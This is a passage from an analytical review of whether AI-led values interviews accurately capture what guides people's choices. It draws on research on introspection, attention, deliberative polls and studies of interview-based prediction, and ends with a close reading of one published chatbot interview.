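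List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) looked in earlier deliberative polls for a pattern that makes a group's rankings easier to combine. In this pattern, people can place the options along a single line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Groups came closer to this pattern after discussion, especially on less prominent issues, which makes voting cycles less likely. People didn't generally agree more about which option was best, but they may have come to agree on what the disagreement was about, which is useful to anyone who has to combine their answers.

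### Interviews without other participants

A person describing their values to a chatbot doesn't get to question opposing experts or discuss immigration with someone whose cousin is undocumented. Participants in the 2024 trial saw other people's values cards only after finishing their own. If information without discussion changes few minds, a developer can't assume that a chatbot that presents both sides of an argument would have the same effect as a deliberative poll.

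The 2024 interview also lacked two safeguards of a deliberative poll, in which the moderator doesn't write anyone's answer and participants complete the final survey in confidence. An interview removes the pressure to agree with a group, but it makes the result depend much more on a single interviewer.

The polls also asked about different things than the interviews did. Few people have a settled view on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and Slovic thinks people are most likely to construct preferences when a choice is complex and unfamiliar. A mother describing how she talks to her bored son has years of experience with the subject, so her answer may be much more stable than a policy rating. Her answer to the 2024 interview's opening question, which is about ChatGPT, may be less stable than her answer about her son.

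Researchers could find out by giving people the attentional interview before and after a deliberative poll, with a control group that did only the interviews. If participants' policy ratings changed a lot while their values cards stayed the same, this would be good evidence for Klingefjord and colleagues' view that a person's values underlie their political positions. If the cards changed as much as the ratings, they would look more like another opinion people had formed while answering.

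## Whether people know what they attended to

Repeating the interview would show whether someone's values card is stable, but a stable card can still be wrong. The attentional method assumes that people can report the criteria that guided a choice. If a father says he looked for signs of curiosity while deciding what to do about his son's homework, the developer has to take his word for it. The father may have been paying attention to the time, and thought of curiosity later because he thinks a good father would notice it.

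### The case against introspection

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as a stranger would. The explanation will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and otherwise wrong.

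In one experiment, psychologists posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the psychologists asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

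Missing a cause like this wouldn't do much harm in an attentional interview. People don't value an item's position on a table, so the interviewer would discard it even if a shopper reported it. Naming something that had no effect is more worrying. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on a shared idea of what makes a scene moving.

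The example closest to a moral choice comes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have strong motives to deny this. Even so, a person interviewed about such an occasion could sincerely say they held back to respect someone's privacy when they had really been waiting for somebody else to act.

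### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these experiments are not a fair sample of everyday choices. They add, however, that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics soon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

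*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the shoppers may have held off choosing the first pairs because they were used to shopping around. If so, a shopper could have known that she compared the pairs in turn and settled on the last, without realising that this favours whatever is on the right. The distinction helps the attentional method, in which people are asked what they looked for, not what caused them to look for it.

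According to Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with them that many studies measure awareness badly, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence that remains. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* adds that people may know what influenced a decision without having been conscious of it at the time. For example, a mother could correctly conclude, a week after a decision, that her son's boredom had determined it. If she then reported that she had attended to his boredom, she would be right about the cause but wrong about her attention.

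### Comparing reports with choices

A better test is to compare what people say mattered with what their choices show. Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this in five studies with 1,144 Americans (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options. The options were hypothetical rental homes in two of these studies and real films in the third. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

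The standard model of such choices is a weighted sum, like the one Keswani and colleagues used for kidney patients. Researchers can find the weights that best explain a person's choices, called fitted weights, and compare them with the weights the person reports.

Suppose a woman choosing between flats has these weights:

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 |
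| Quiet | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Garden | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The correlation is calculated from the differences found by taking each weight minus the average weight, which is 0.4 in both columns. Multiplying each fitted difference by the reported difference beside it and adding the four products gives 0.32. The squared differences add up to 0.40 in each column, so the correlation is 0.32 divided by 0.40, or 0.80.

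That is a strong correlation, but she is wrong about which attribute matters most to her. Suppose flat A scores 0.9 for size and 0.4 for quiet, flat B scores 0.4 and 0.9, and they are otherwise the same. Counting only size and quiet, A totals 0.96 and B totals 0.86 with the fitted weights, but B totals 0.10 more than A with the reported weights. A list of what she says she attended to would also include the garden, which did not affect her choices, and leave out the kitchen.

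Many people don't use a full weighted sum. Earlier research on self-knowledge assumed that they did, which could make an accurate report look mistaken. Morris and colleagues therefore allowed for three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noticing which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

People can combine these shortcuts, which gives six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. The researchers identified the method that best explained each person's choices and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Participants also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done.

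| Result | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the whole method 17% of the time. About half the people in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only slightly. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess, 0.44, was too low. The scientists were almost exactly right about how many people would identify their whole method.

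Morris and colleagues ran two further studies to check whether people could have reported their weights this accurately just by noticing what they kept choosing. Each observer saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people know something about their choices that an outsider can't easily infer from seeing them. Morris and colleagues think this is probably introspection, though they can't rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of choosing a home in real life.

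Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as more reflective or insightful weren't reliably more accurate. So the greater clarity that participants reported in the 2024 trial is weak evidence that their cards were accurate.

### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, got less encouraging results with a decision that matters more to most people. In four studies, participants made 14 choices among three hypothetical high schools, which differed in attributes such as graduation rates and ratings from parents. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the fitted ones ranged from 0.45 to 0.54 across studies and versions of the task. Parents of high-school-age children did no better than a general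 sample. Earlier studies that measured people's weights in two different ways had typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't produce a correlation of 1, because a few choices reveal someone's weights only roughly. Cash and Oppenheimer estimated the ceiling by simulating people who chose strictly by the weights real participants had stated. In the first study, the correlation was 0.79 for the simulated people and 0.52 for the real ones. But the simulated people never wavered or clicked the wrong school, so the true ceiling is probably lower and the gap smaller.

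Stated and fitted weights pointed to different schools in 16–21% of choices. Some of these disagreements would remain even if people knew their own weights perfectly, but a parent who relied on the stated weights might well visit the wrong schools.

The correlations in the two papers measure different things. Morris and colleagues checked whether the attributes a person called important were the ones that drove her choices. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, to see whether those who claimed to give it more weight than others actually gave it more. Someone can rank her own criteria correctly and still misjudge how she compares with other people. A values card describes one person, so the figures from Morris and colleagues are more relevant to it. Those figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how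 they were choosing.

### What people ignore

A values card needs a correct list of what the person attended to, but it doesn't need weights. Researchers who run choice experiments study a similar problem called attribute non-attendance, in which a person ignores some of the information about the options. They can ask people which attributes they ignored, or estimate from the choices how many people gave an attribute no weight. Iles and Rose (2014) say in *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* that the literature is inconclusive about which method is better.

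Their own survey, which asked villagers in northern India where they would seek treatment for a fever, shows that the statistical estimates can be unstable. Among literate villagers who answered one version of the survey and had had a fever in the past year, they estimated that 5% had ignored the type of medicine on offer. When they added people whose last fever was longer ago, the estimate rose to 82%. Such a large difference is unlikely to be real. A zero weight also doesn't prove that someone ignored an attribute, because they may have considered the medicine and not minded which kind they got.

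Eye-tracking checks this more directly. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd*, recorded where 32 people looked while choosing between medicines. Everyone or nearly everyone looked at each attribute at least once when the medicines had three attributes, but only about half did when they had eight. On the questions that showed a price, an average of about 16% of people never looked at it. Yet most participants said that every attribute was potentially relevant to their decision. That doesn't contradict the eye-tracking, since they weren't claiming to have used every attribute, but an interviewer who asked what mattered could easily have listed price for someone who hadn't looked at it.

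Most participants also looked at a larger share of the attributes on some questions than on others. An attentional policy is supposed to be what a person attends to across choices of the same kind. If attention varies this much between similar choices a minute apart, a single remembered choice may not reveal a policy.

### Attention as a cause of choice

The attentional method treats attention as a sign of what someone values, but attention may also influence what they choose. The attentional drift-diffusion model, which the economist Ian Krajbich and colleagues proposed in 2010, describes how this could happen when a hungry person chooses between two snacks. She gradually accumulates evidence for one snack or the other, with some random noise, and makes her choice when the total reaches a threshold. While she looks at one snack, the value of the other counts for only a fraction of what it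 would otherwise, written θ. The average movement of the evidence, with positive numbers favouring A, is proportional to:

Looking at A: value of A − θ × value of B

Looking at B: θ × value of A − value of B

Krajbich and colleagues estimated θ, the weight given to the value of the option a person isn't looking at, to be 0.3. Suppose someone rates A at 5 and B at 4. While she looks at A, the evidence moves towards A at a rate of 5 − (0.3 × 4), or 3.8. While she looks at B, it moves towards B at a rate of 4 − (0.3 × 5), or 2.5. If she divides her time equally, she will usually choose A. But if she spends more than about 60% of the time looking at B, the evidence will on average favour B, even though she likes A more.

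Something similar could happen with considerations. A woman deciding whether to move closer to her parents might dwell on money because a large bill arrived that morning, and decide to stay where she is. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that she had attended to the cost, and the cost could have been why she stayed, even if she cares more about something else.

The effect of looking is probably much smaller than a θ of 0.3 implies. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) reanalysed data from six food-choice studies. If the model were right, the last snack someone looked at would predict their choice better when they liked both snacks a lot, but it didn't. The paper proposes that people often make up their minds and then look at their chosen snack just before they press the button. This explains much of the link between looking and choosing,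 but not all of it, because people who look longer at the first snack are more likely to choose it even if they then look at the other.

Experiments that control what people look at give a better idea of how much looking affects choice. According to a meta-analysis the paper cites, they typically shift choices by only about 2–4 percentage points from an even split. Looking is also an unreliable sign of liking, because people who have to reject one of two snacks look more at the one they reject.

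Glancing at a snack is different from weighing a consideration for a week, so these figures don't apply directly to moral choices. But an interviewer who asks about a consideration also draws attention to it, which could affect what the participant says next.

### When giving reasons changes a preference

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that analysing a preference can change it. In their first study, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who hadn't. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe a version of the experiment for teaching, in which the control group instead lists reasons for choosing a college major. The researchers discard what both groups wrote, and the ratings are anonymous and collected by an experimenter who doesn't know which group each person is in. Participants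 therefore have little need to match their ratings to their reasons to appear consistent.

In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler argue that giving reasons can focus people on criteria that aren't the best ones, while evaluating everything makes the options seem more alike. This study supports the first with a larger sample and a more important decision, though a replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

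Agreement with experts is a questionable standard here. A student who disagrees with the experts may like a different jam, and no panel can say what a parent ought to care about. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people's new attitudes might be better informed, but suspect that the change can do harm because people often choose well when left alone. Any change, even an improvement, is a problem for an interviewer trying to record what guided an earlier choice. This also complicates the advice to prompt people for considerations they have forgotten. Prompting may produce a more complete list, but it could also change how much the person cares about each item.

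According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons is most likely to distort people's judgement when they aren't experts, while experts' feelings and reasons tend to agree. If so, a mother's account of how she deals with her own son, where she has experience, should be more reliable than her view of how ChatGPT ought to advise a stranger.

### From flats to moral choices

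The best evidence that people know what guided their choices comes from tasks that made this easy. Morris and colleagues' participants saw the same nine attributes in every choice and again when they reported how much weight they had given each one, so they never had to think of a criterion themselves. An attentional interview provides no list, and people who try to list what matters to them in a decision often miss about half of it. Before showing the rating scales, Morris and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen. Those answers would be much closer to what an interviewer hears, but the 2025 paper doesn't analyse them.

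Participants were also reporting on something they had just done 100 times. A woman remembering when her brother asked her to lie for him is recalling one choice, perhaps from years ago, and may have told the story many times since. Researchers can't estimate nine weights from one choice, so they can't check her account in the same way. She also has more reason to get it wrong than someone choosing a flat. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices people may prefer not to know about their biases, or not to admit them.

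Some of the differences favour the interview. People think harder about whether to lie for a brother than about the fortieth pair of flats they are asked to compare, and they often talk it over with someone at the time. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately if it was noticeable and plausible, as a brother's fear or a promise usually is. But their theory also predicts that people will report a plausible consideration even when it played no part in the choice.

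People can therefore probably name the main thing they cared about in a decision they struggled over. The fourth or fifth item on a values card deserves much less trust, since it may be there only because a caring person would be expected to notice it.

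## Whether interviews predict what people choose

An attentional policy should carry over between choices of the same kind, so an interview about one choice should help someone else predict the person's other choices of that kind. But a card that correctly describes what someone cared about in one decision may not help predict the next. For example, a father who looked for signs of curiosity when his son refused to do his homework might think mainly about the cost of lessons when the boy wants to give up the piano.

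An interview helps predict people's choices only to the extent that it improves on what could be guessed without it. If 70% of parents would let a boy give up the piano, anyone can be right 70% of the time by predicting that every parent will, so an interview has predictive validity only if its predictions are right more often than that.

### An hour-long interview and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested this with 46 adults, most of them in their twenties. Each spent about an hour typing answers to questions from a language model. The first ten were open questions on set themes, such as fears, coping with stress and conflicts between values. The next three to five followed up on answers that were unclear, inconsistent, emotional or especially characteristic of the person. The model then wrote a summary.

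Participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. They chose from three or four options in 17 of the dilemmas, gave a rating on a five-point scale in seven, and gave a ranking in one. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of the transcript.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
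| Full transcript, with follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The commonest answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Predictions made with the full transcript were less than one percentage point more accurate than those made with no information, and always predicting the most common answer was slightly more accurate than either. The study was small, but probably large enough to detect a large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the transcript's advantage over no information runs from −2.4 to 4.1 points. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a model from another company, also did no better with the full transcript (35.7%) than without it (37.2%).

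Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions. One asked for a principle they usually follow and a time they broke it. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the fixed questions drew shorter answers and came after the dilemmas. But accuracy for these participants was 39.1% with the core answers alone, so neither kind of follow-up added much.

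The transcripts did contain information about personality. With two guesses, GPT-5 identified a participant's Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 personality types) 33% of the time from the core answers alone and 54% of the time when it also had the follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not the policies people use to make decisions. The evidence about traits is fairly weak because participants reported their own types and could name two if they were unsure.

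### What was missing from the transcripts

Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas to find out whether the transcripts lacked the necessary information or GPT-5 had used them badly. For each error, Claude was given the transcript, the participant's answer, the prediction and GPT-5's reasoning. It first looked for a passage that would help a careful reader tell which option the person would choose, and found none for 85% of the errors. In the rest, GPT-5 had overlooked the passage (4%), failed to combine passages from different parts of the interview (4%) or drawn the wrong conclusion from a relevant one (7%).

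The 85% figure probably somewhat overstates how often the transcript was uninformative. An auditor who knows that a prediction was wrong may be quicker to decide that the transcript contained no useful evidence. The same auditor found useful evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions, against 15% of wrong ones. It also had instructions not to count a passage as evidence if the passage supported the wrong prediction as strongly as the true answer. The 85% therefore includes some transcripts that supported the wrong prediction, as well as those with nothing relevant.

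A second audit avoided the hindsight problem by showing the auditor only a transcript and a dilemma, and asking whether the transcript favoured any option. The auditor found relevant evidence in 52% of 782 cases, though the participant had said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine. When it found evidence, the option it thought most likely was the participant's real answer 35% of the time. Guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases.

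This is the most damaging result for interviews, because someone who relied on the participants' own words would have done worse than someone who ignored them. This could happen because a self-description can be relevant to a dilemma without settling it. For example, a woman who describes herself as loyal might forgive a friend who keeps cancelling, or might end the friendship because she expects loyalty in return.

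No human checked either audit. A second language model repeated both and reached similar conclusions, but it came from the same company as GPT-5.

Another possible explanation is that the participants' answers were too unstable for anyone to predict. The 25 questions included five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same side in only 33% of them. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a person can be patient about one kind of reward and impatient about another. But Su and colleagues never gave anyone the same dilemma twice, so we don't know how accurate even a perfect interview could have been.

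### Why longer interviews predicted survey answers

A much larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), found that interviews do help. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses each transcript to predict how that person would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

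The simulation based on a person's interview matched their real answers 69.4% of the time. A simulation given only demographic facts such as age, race and political party matched 60.4%, and always predicting the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The interview-based simulation's accuracy was therefore about halfway between that of predicting the most common answer and people's own consistency. Several of the researchers have since founded or taken a stake in a company that sells such simulations, but people's own repeat answers are a demanding standard of comparison.

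Sample size can't explain why the two studies differ, because an improvement of nine or ten points is far outside the range consistent with the dilemma study's results.

The more likely reason is that they predicted different things. The two-hour interview and the survey covered much of the same ground, such as family, work, religion and politics. Even after Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, participants had directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews, and had given a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. That inference helps predict her survey answer, but it wouldn't help predict how she will treat an unreliable friend.

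Park and colleagues also used the interviews to predict people's choices, but the interviews didn't help. The same participants played five economic games for real money, including one about how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interviews missed people's choices by 0.28 on average. Predictions from demographics missed by 0.27, and guessing the average choice in each game missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21, so a better method could have improved on the guess, but only slightly. The researchers suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they act on that view when money or reputation is at stake.

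So both results can be true. Someone who listens to a person's life story for two hours will learn a lot about that person's circumstances and opinions, but may still not know what the person would do when two of their values conflict. A developer could reasonably use an interview like this to help a chatbot understand a user's background. Su and colleagues advise against letting an AI agent built from such an interview make value-laden decisions without checking with the person, and this evidence seems to support that advice.

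### Whether better follow-up questions help

Values interviews depend heavily on follow-up questions, so it matters whether these improve predictions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered test. The researchers randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two half-hour studies about replacing windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them adaptive questions, while the other 154 answered fixed open questions aloud, with no follow-ups. Both versions cost about $33 per person.

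The follow-ups produced much fuller answers. On the open questions, people with the AI interviewer spoke for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes for people with fixed questions. The AI interviews yielded 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from the fixed-question group, which was slightly larger.

A language model then predicted how each person had rated two mailings and two commercials from a window company. With either kind of interview, its predictions were off by about one point on a five-point scale. Predictions from demographics alone were nearly as accurate, and adding the interview reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point. Follow-up questions are therefore useful for discovering what people might care about. A developer could learn from them that users want something nobody on the team had considered. But length and specificity alone don't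 make a values card more likely to predict its owner's choices.

Seeing the person do a similar task helped the model more. When it also had a participant's ratings of one commercial and their comments on it, its average error on the other commercial fell, and the same was true of the mailings. Across the two commercials and two mailings, the average error fell from 1.03 points to 0.85. Some of this improvement may only reflect learning whether a person tends to give high scores, because the same help made little difference when the model had to rank marketing claims.

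The participants' comments also provide a rough test of whether what people attend to predicts their judgments. After rating each mailing or commercial, people said what had stood out to them most and what could be improved. When Deng and colleagues gave the model a person's comments on the item whose rating it had to predict, its average error fell only from 0.85 points to 0.74. Rating a commercial for windows is hardly a meaningful choice, and noticing a slogan is not the same as having an attentional policy. Still, the result suggests that even an accurate report of what someone attended to may leave much of their verdict unexplained.

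### Interviews compared with ratings and written descriptions

None of this would count against interviews if the alternatives were worse. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods that each took up to five minutes. Some of the 388 participants answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or about invented test cases. Others wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. In the part of the study about recommending articles, two more groups labelled articles as ones they would or wouldn't read. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from each person's earlier responses.

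For articles, GPT-4's questions worked significantly better than labelling, and open questions did particularly well. This is probably because an answer like "I like reading about tennis" covers many articles, while a label covers only one.

In the moral part of the study, researchers asked 121 people when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Predictions based on people's answers to GPT-4's questions were significantly better than predictions made with no information about the person. The yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than written paragraphs, but with only about 30 people per method, the difference could have been due to chance. The study had no labelling group, so it can't show whether talking about stealing bread is more informative than judging a few cases of it.

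This result looks more encouraging than the one from the 25 dilemmas, probably because GPT-4 asked people about stealing bread and then predicted their judgements on that same subject. But Li and colleagues didn't compare its predictions with always guessing the most common answer, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how people in general judge these cases rather than how a particular person does.

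People who wrote paragraphs also tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the moral part, they rated their coverage of the important issues 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. In the part about which strings of text look like email addresses, someone wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer's questions can bring up such cases, and participants generally found answering them no more demanding than writing.

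*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) provides the closest comparison between a conversation and a set of judgements. In the first experiment, 21 people judged whether a figure in a simple apple-picking game was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk. Participants explained their verdicts on a few examples to a chatbot, which guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and asked for a response. It then asked about the case it was least sure of. Afterwards, participants judged 50 cases.

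| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explained examples but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a small model trained on 30 of the person's own judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Average time for the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Approximate time for 30 judgements | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

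The times in the last row assume that people worked through all 50 judgements at a steady pace. Reflection did better than explained examples in both experiments, although nine people is a very small sample. It was more accurate than plain judgements for respect but took twice as long. For the car, plain judgements were 14 points more accurate and took less than half the time.

The difference between the two tasks makes sense. The researchers had already described each car dilemma with 26 numbers, covering things like who would be harmed, so the small model only had to learn how much each one counted. A different model that had to learn from pictures of the dilemmas was only 67% accurate. In the apple game, participants used 12 different features between them, some of which involved a sequence of actions, such as whether the figure collected rubbish before picking apples. Mentioning a rule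 like that is much easier than conveying it through 30 verdicts.

However, these figures don't isolate the effect of the conversation. GPT-3.5, a fairly weak language model by current standards, made the predictions from the conversations, while small neural networks learned from the judgements. A fairer test would give both kinds of record to the same model. Participants also made their judgements after the conversation, and some had changed their idea of respect during it.

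In the much larger General Social Survey study, Park and colleagues also predicted each answer from the person's answers to the other survey questions, without the interview. These predictions were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for those based on the interview. The survey session, which included other tests as well, took a median of 55 minutes, less than half as long as the interview. Combining the two raised accuracy to 72.8%, so each contained information the other lacked. The survey did better on questions about attitudes, and the interview did better on people's background and work, among other topics.

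These studies suggest that interviews are most useful when nobody knows in advance which features matter. Once a researcher can list the features, ratings are usually quicker and may well be more accurate. None of the studies compares interviews with pairwise ratings of chatbot replies, the comparison developers most need.

### Values inferred from ordinary conversations

A special interview might be unnecessary if a chatbot could infer people's values from what they already tell it. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. A language model then predicted their answers to a 57-question survey based on Schwartz's theory. The predictions matched their real answers moderately well, but the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. At the end, 13 of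 the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

A match with a survey shows that two ways of measuring values agree, but it doesn't show that either predicts behaviour. Most participants were convinced, but that is little evidence that interviews predict what people choose.

The one piece of evidence about choices comes from a single participant, who also co-wrote the dilemma study. They asked an assistant with months of their stored conversations to predict their answers to the 25 dilemmas, and it was right 39% of the time. For the same person, GPT-5 was right 63% of the time with the interview transcript and 50% with no information about them. One case proves very little, especially as the assistant had already seen the study's materials. But it doesn't support the hope that a chatbot will learn how someone makes decisions just by talking to them for long enough.

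### Whether a second interview would give the same result

None of these studies interviewed the same person twice to see whether the results matched. Park and colleagues came closest by repeating the survey, the personality test and the games after two weeks, but they didn't repeat the interview. We therefore know how stable people's survey answers are but can only guess about their interview answers.

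Two findings give indirect evidence about reliability. In pilot tests for the General Social Survey study, transcripts from the AI interviewer were as useful for prediction as those from trained human interviewers. In the dilemma study, the interviewing model wrote new questions for every participant, and Su and colleagues measured how similar the questions were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.61 for questions on the same theme and 0.34 for questions on different themes. So the interviewer covered the same themes consistently, but this doesn't show that a person would answer the same way a second time.

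A retest of values cards would have to separate two sources of change. The software might write a different card from the same conversation, which a researcher could check in minutes by running it again on old transcripts. The person might also describe a different value on a different day. Checking this would require a second interview, perhaps two weeks later, and judges who didn't know which cards came from the same person. If the judges couldn't match a person's two cards more often than chance, there would be little point in testing whether the cards predict anything.

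### Testing the attentional interview itself

The failure to predict dilemmas does not show that the attentional method fails, because the interviewer never asked what participants had attended to in similar choices. It asked about fears, identity and coping, which were not the subjects of the dilemmas. Su and colleagues recommend asking short questions about what people have done, rather than about their ideals, and giving those questions the same structure as the decisions to be predicted. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot tries to ask quite similar questions.

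The four fixed follow-ups went in this direction by asking about real compromises and broken principles, but they didn't help. A defender can say that participants chose their own examples, which might have had nothing to do with the dilemmas. Su and colleagues also conclude that the questions need to be even closer to the dilemmas. The results for stolen bread and window commercials suggest they may be right.

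But this remedy weakens the case for the attentional method, because if an interview predicts well only when it asks about nearly the same choice, a developer might as well ask people to make that choice and explain it. The 2024 trial inferred how a chatbot should answer a stranger from how participants act in their own lives, and the evidence so far is least encouraging for inferences between such different situations.

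Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that they aren't trying to predict behaviour, because people often fall short of their values and a chatbot should follow the values rather than the behaviour. This is a fair point about a parent who believes in patience but shouts anyway. It is less persuasive for the 25 dilemmas, where people had time to think about what they would do in an imaginary situation. The method would also be very hard to test if every wrong prediction could count as a lapse.

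A better test would use choices about chatbot replies, since the cards are meant to guide those replies. A researcher could interview people as in the 2024 trial, wait two weeks, and then show each person pairs of replies to new questions. One reply would follow the person's own card, and the other would follow a card from a stranger who had discussed the same scenario, but the person wouldn't be told this. If the cards capture something individual, people should prefer the reply based on their own card clearly more than half the time. CoVal's pooled criteria predicted choices a little over 60% of the time, which gives a rough standard for comparison. The researcher should also collect 15 minutes of ordinary pairwise ratings from the same people, to see whether the cards or the ratings predict their preferences better for the same amount of their time.

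## How far the interviewer shapes the answer

People could pass that test even if the interviewer had shaped their answers. Suppose an interviewer persuades a mother that she values patience above all. Two weeks later she may well prefer the more patient reply, and the researcher would conclude that her card had been accurate from the start. To rule this out, the researcher needs to know how much of the card came from the interviewer.

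Even an interviewer with no agenda can influence a card at six points. The examples in the table come from the one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, in which the participant began by calling abortion murder.

| Point | What the interviewer affects | Example from the published interview |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Which values are likely to come up | A Christian girl asks about abortion, so religion is already part of the question |
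| Wording | What kind of answer seems appropriate | The chatbot asks what a reply should consider, not whether abortion is wrong |
| Follow-up questions | Which part of an answer gets explored | The chatbot asks about decisions guided by faith, not about killing |
| Paraphrase | What the person appears to have said | A failure to consider the outcome becomes a habit of reflecting on it |
| Draft card | Which points survive, and in whose words | The card mentions "loyalty and blessing" but not killing |
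| Request for approval | How easy it is to disagree | The chatbot asks three times and never changes the card |

### One interview in detail

In her first message, the participant advised doing what Jesus would want and said that an abortion would kill a baby with a soul. The chatbot's first paraphrase kept both ideas, saying that she saw life as sacred and believed in following religious teachings. She replied with the commandment against killing and added that God never made an exception for babies. This time the chatbot mentioned only her faith and asked what she pays attention to in decisions "aligned with your faith". For the rest of the interview, it did not mention killing or the sanctity of life.

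When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The example fits the method poorly, since she was describing a choice in which she would not have followed the value. She remembered being scared and worried, and not fully considering the outcome of her actions. The chatbot replied that when she makes decisions, she seems to consider her fear, other people's feelings and the full outcomes. This reversed what she had said about outcomes, but she didn't correct it. She had also said that she thinks of how others would feel, so the chatbot may have taken the whole message as a lesson she had learned.

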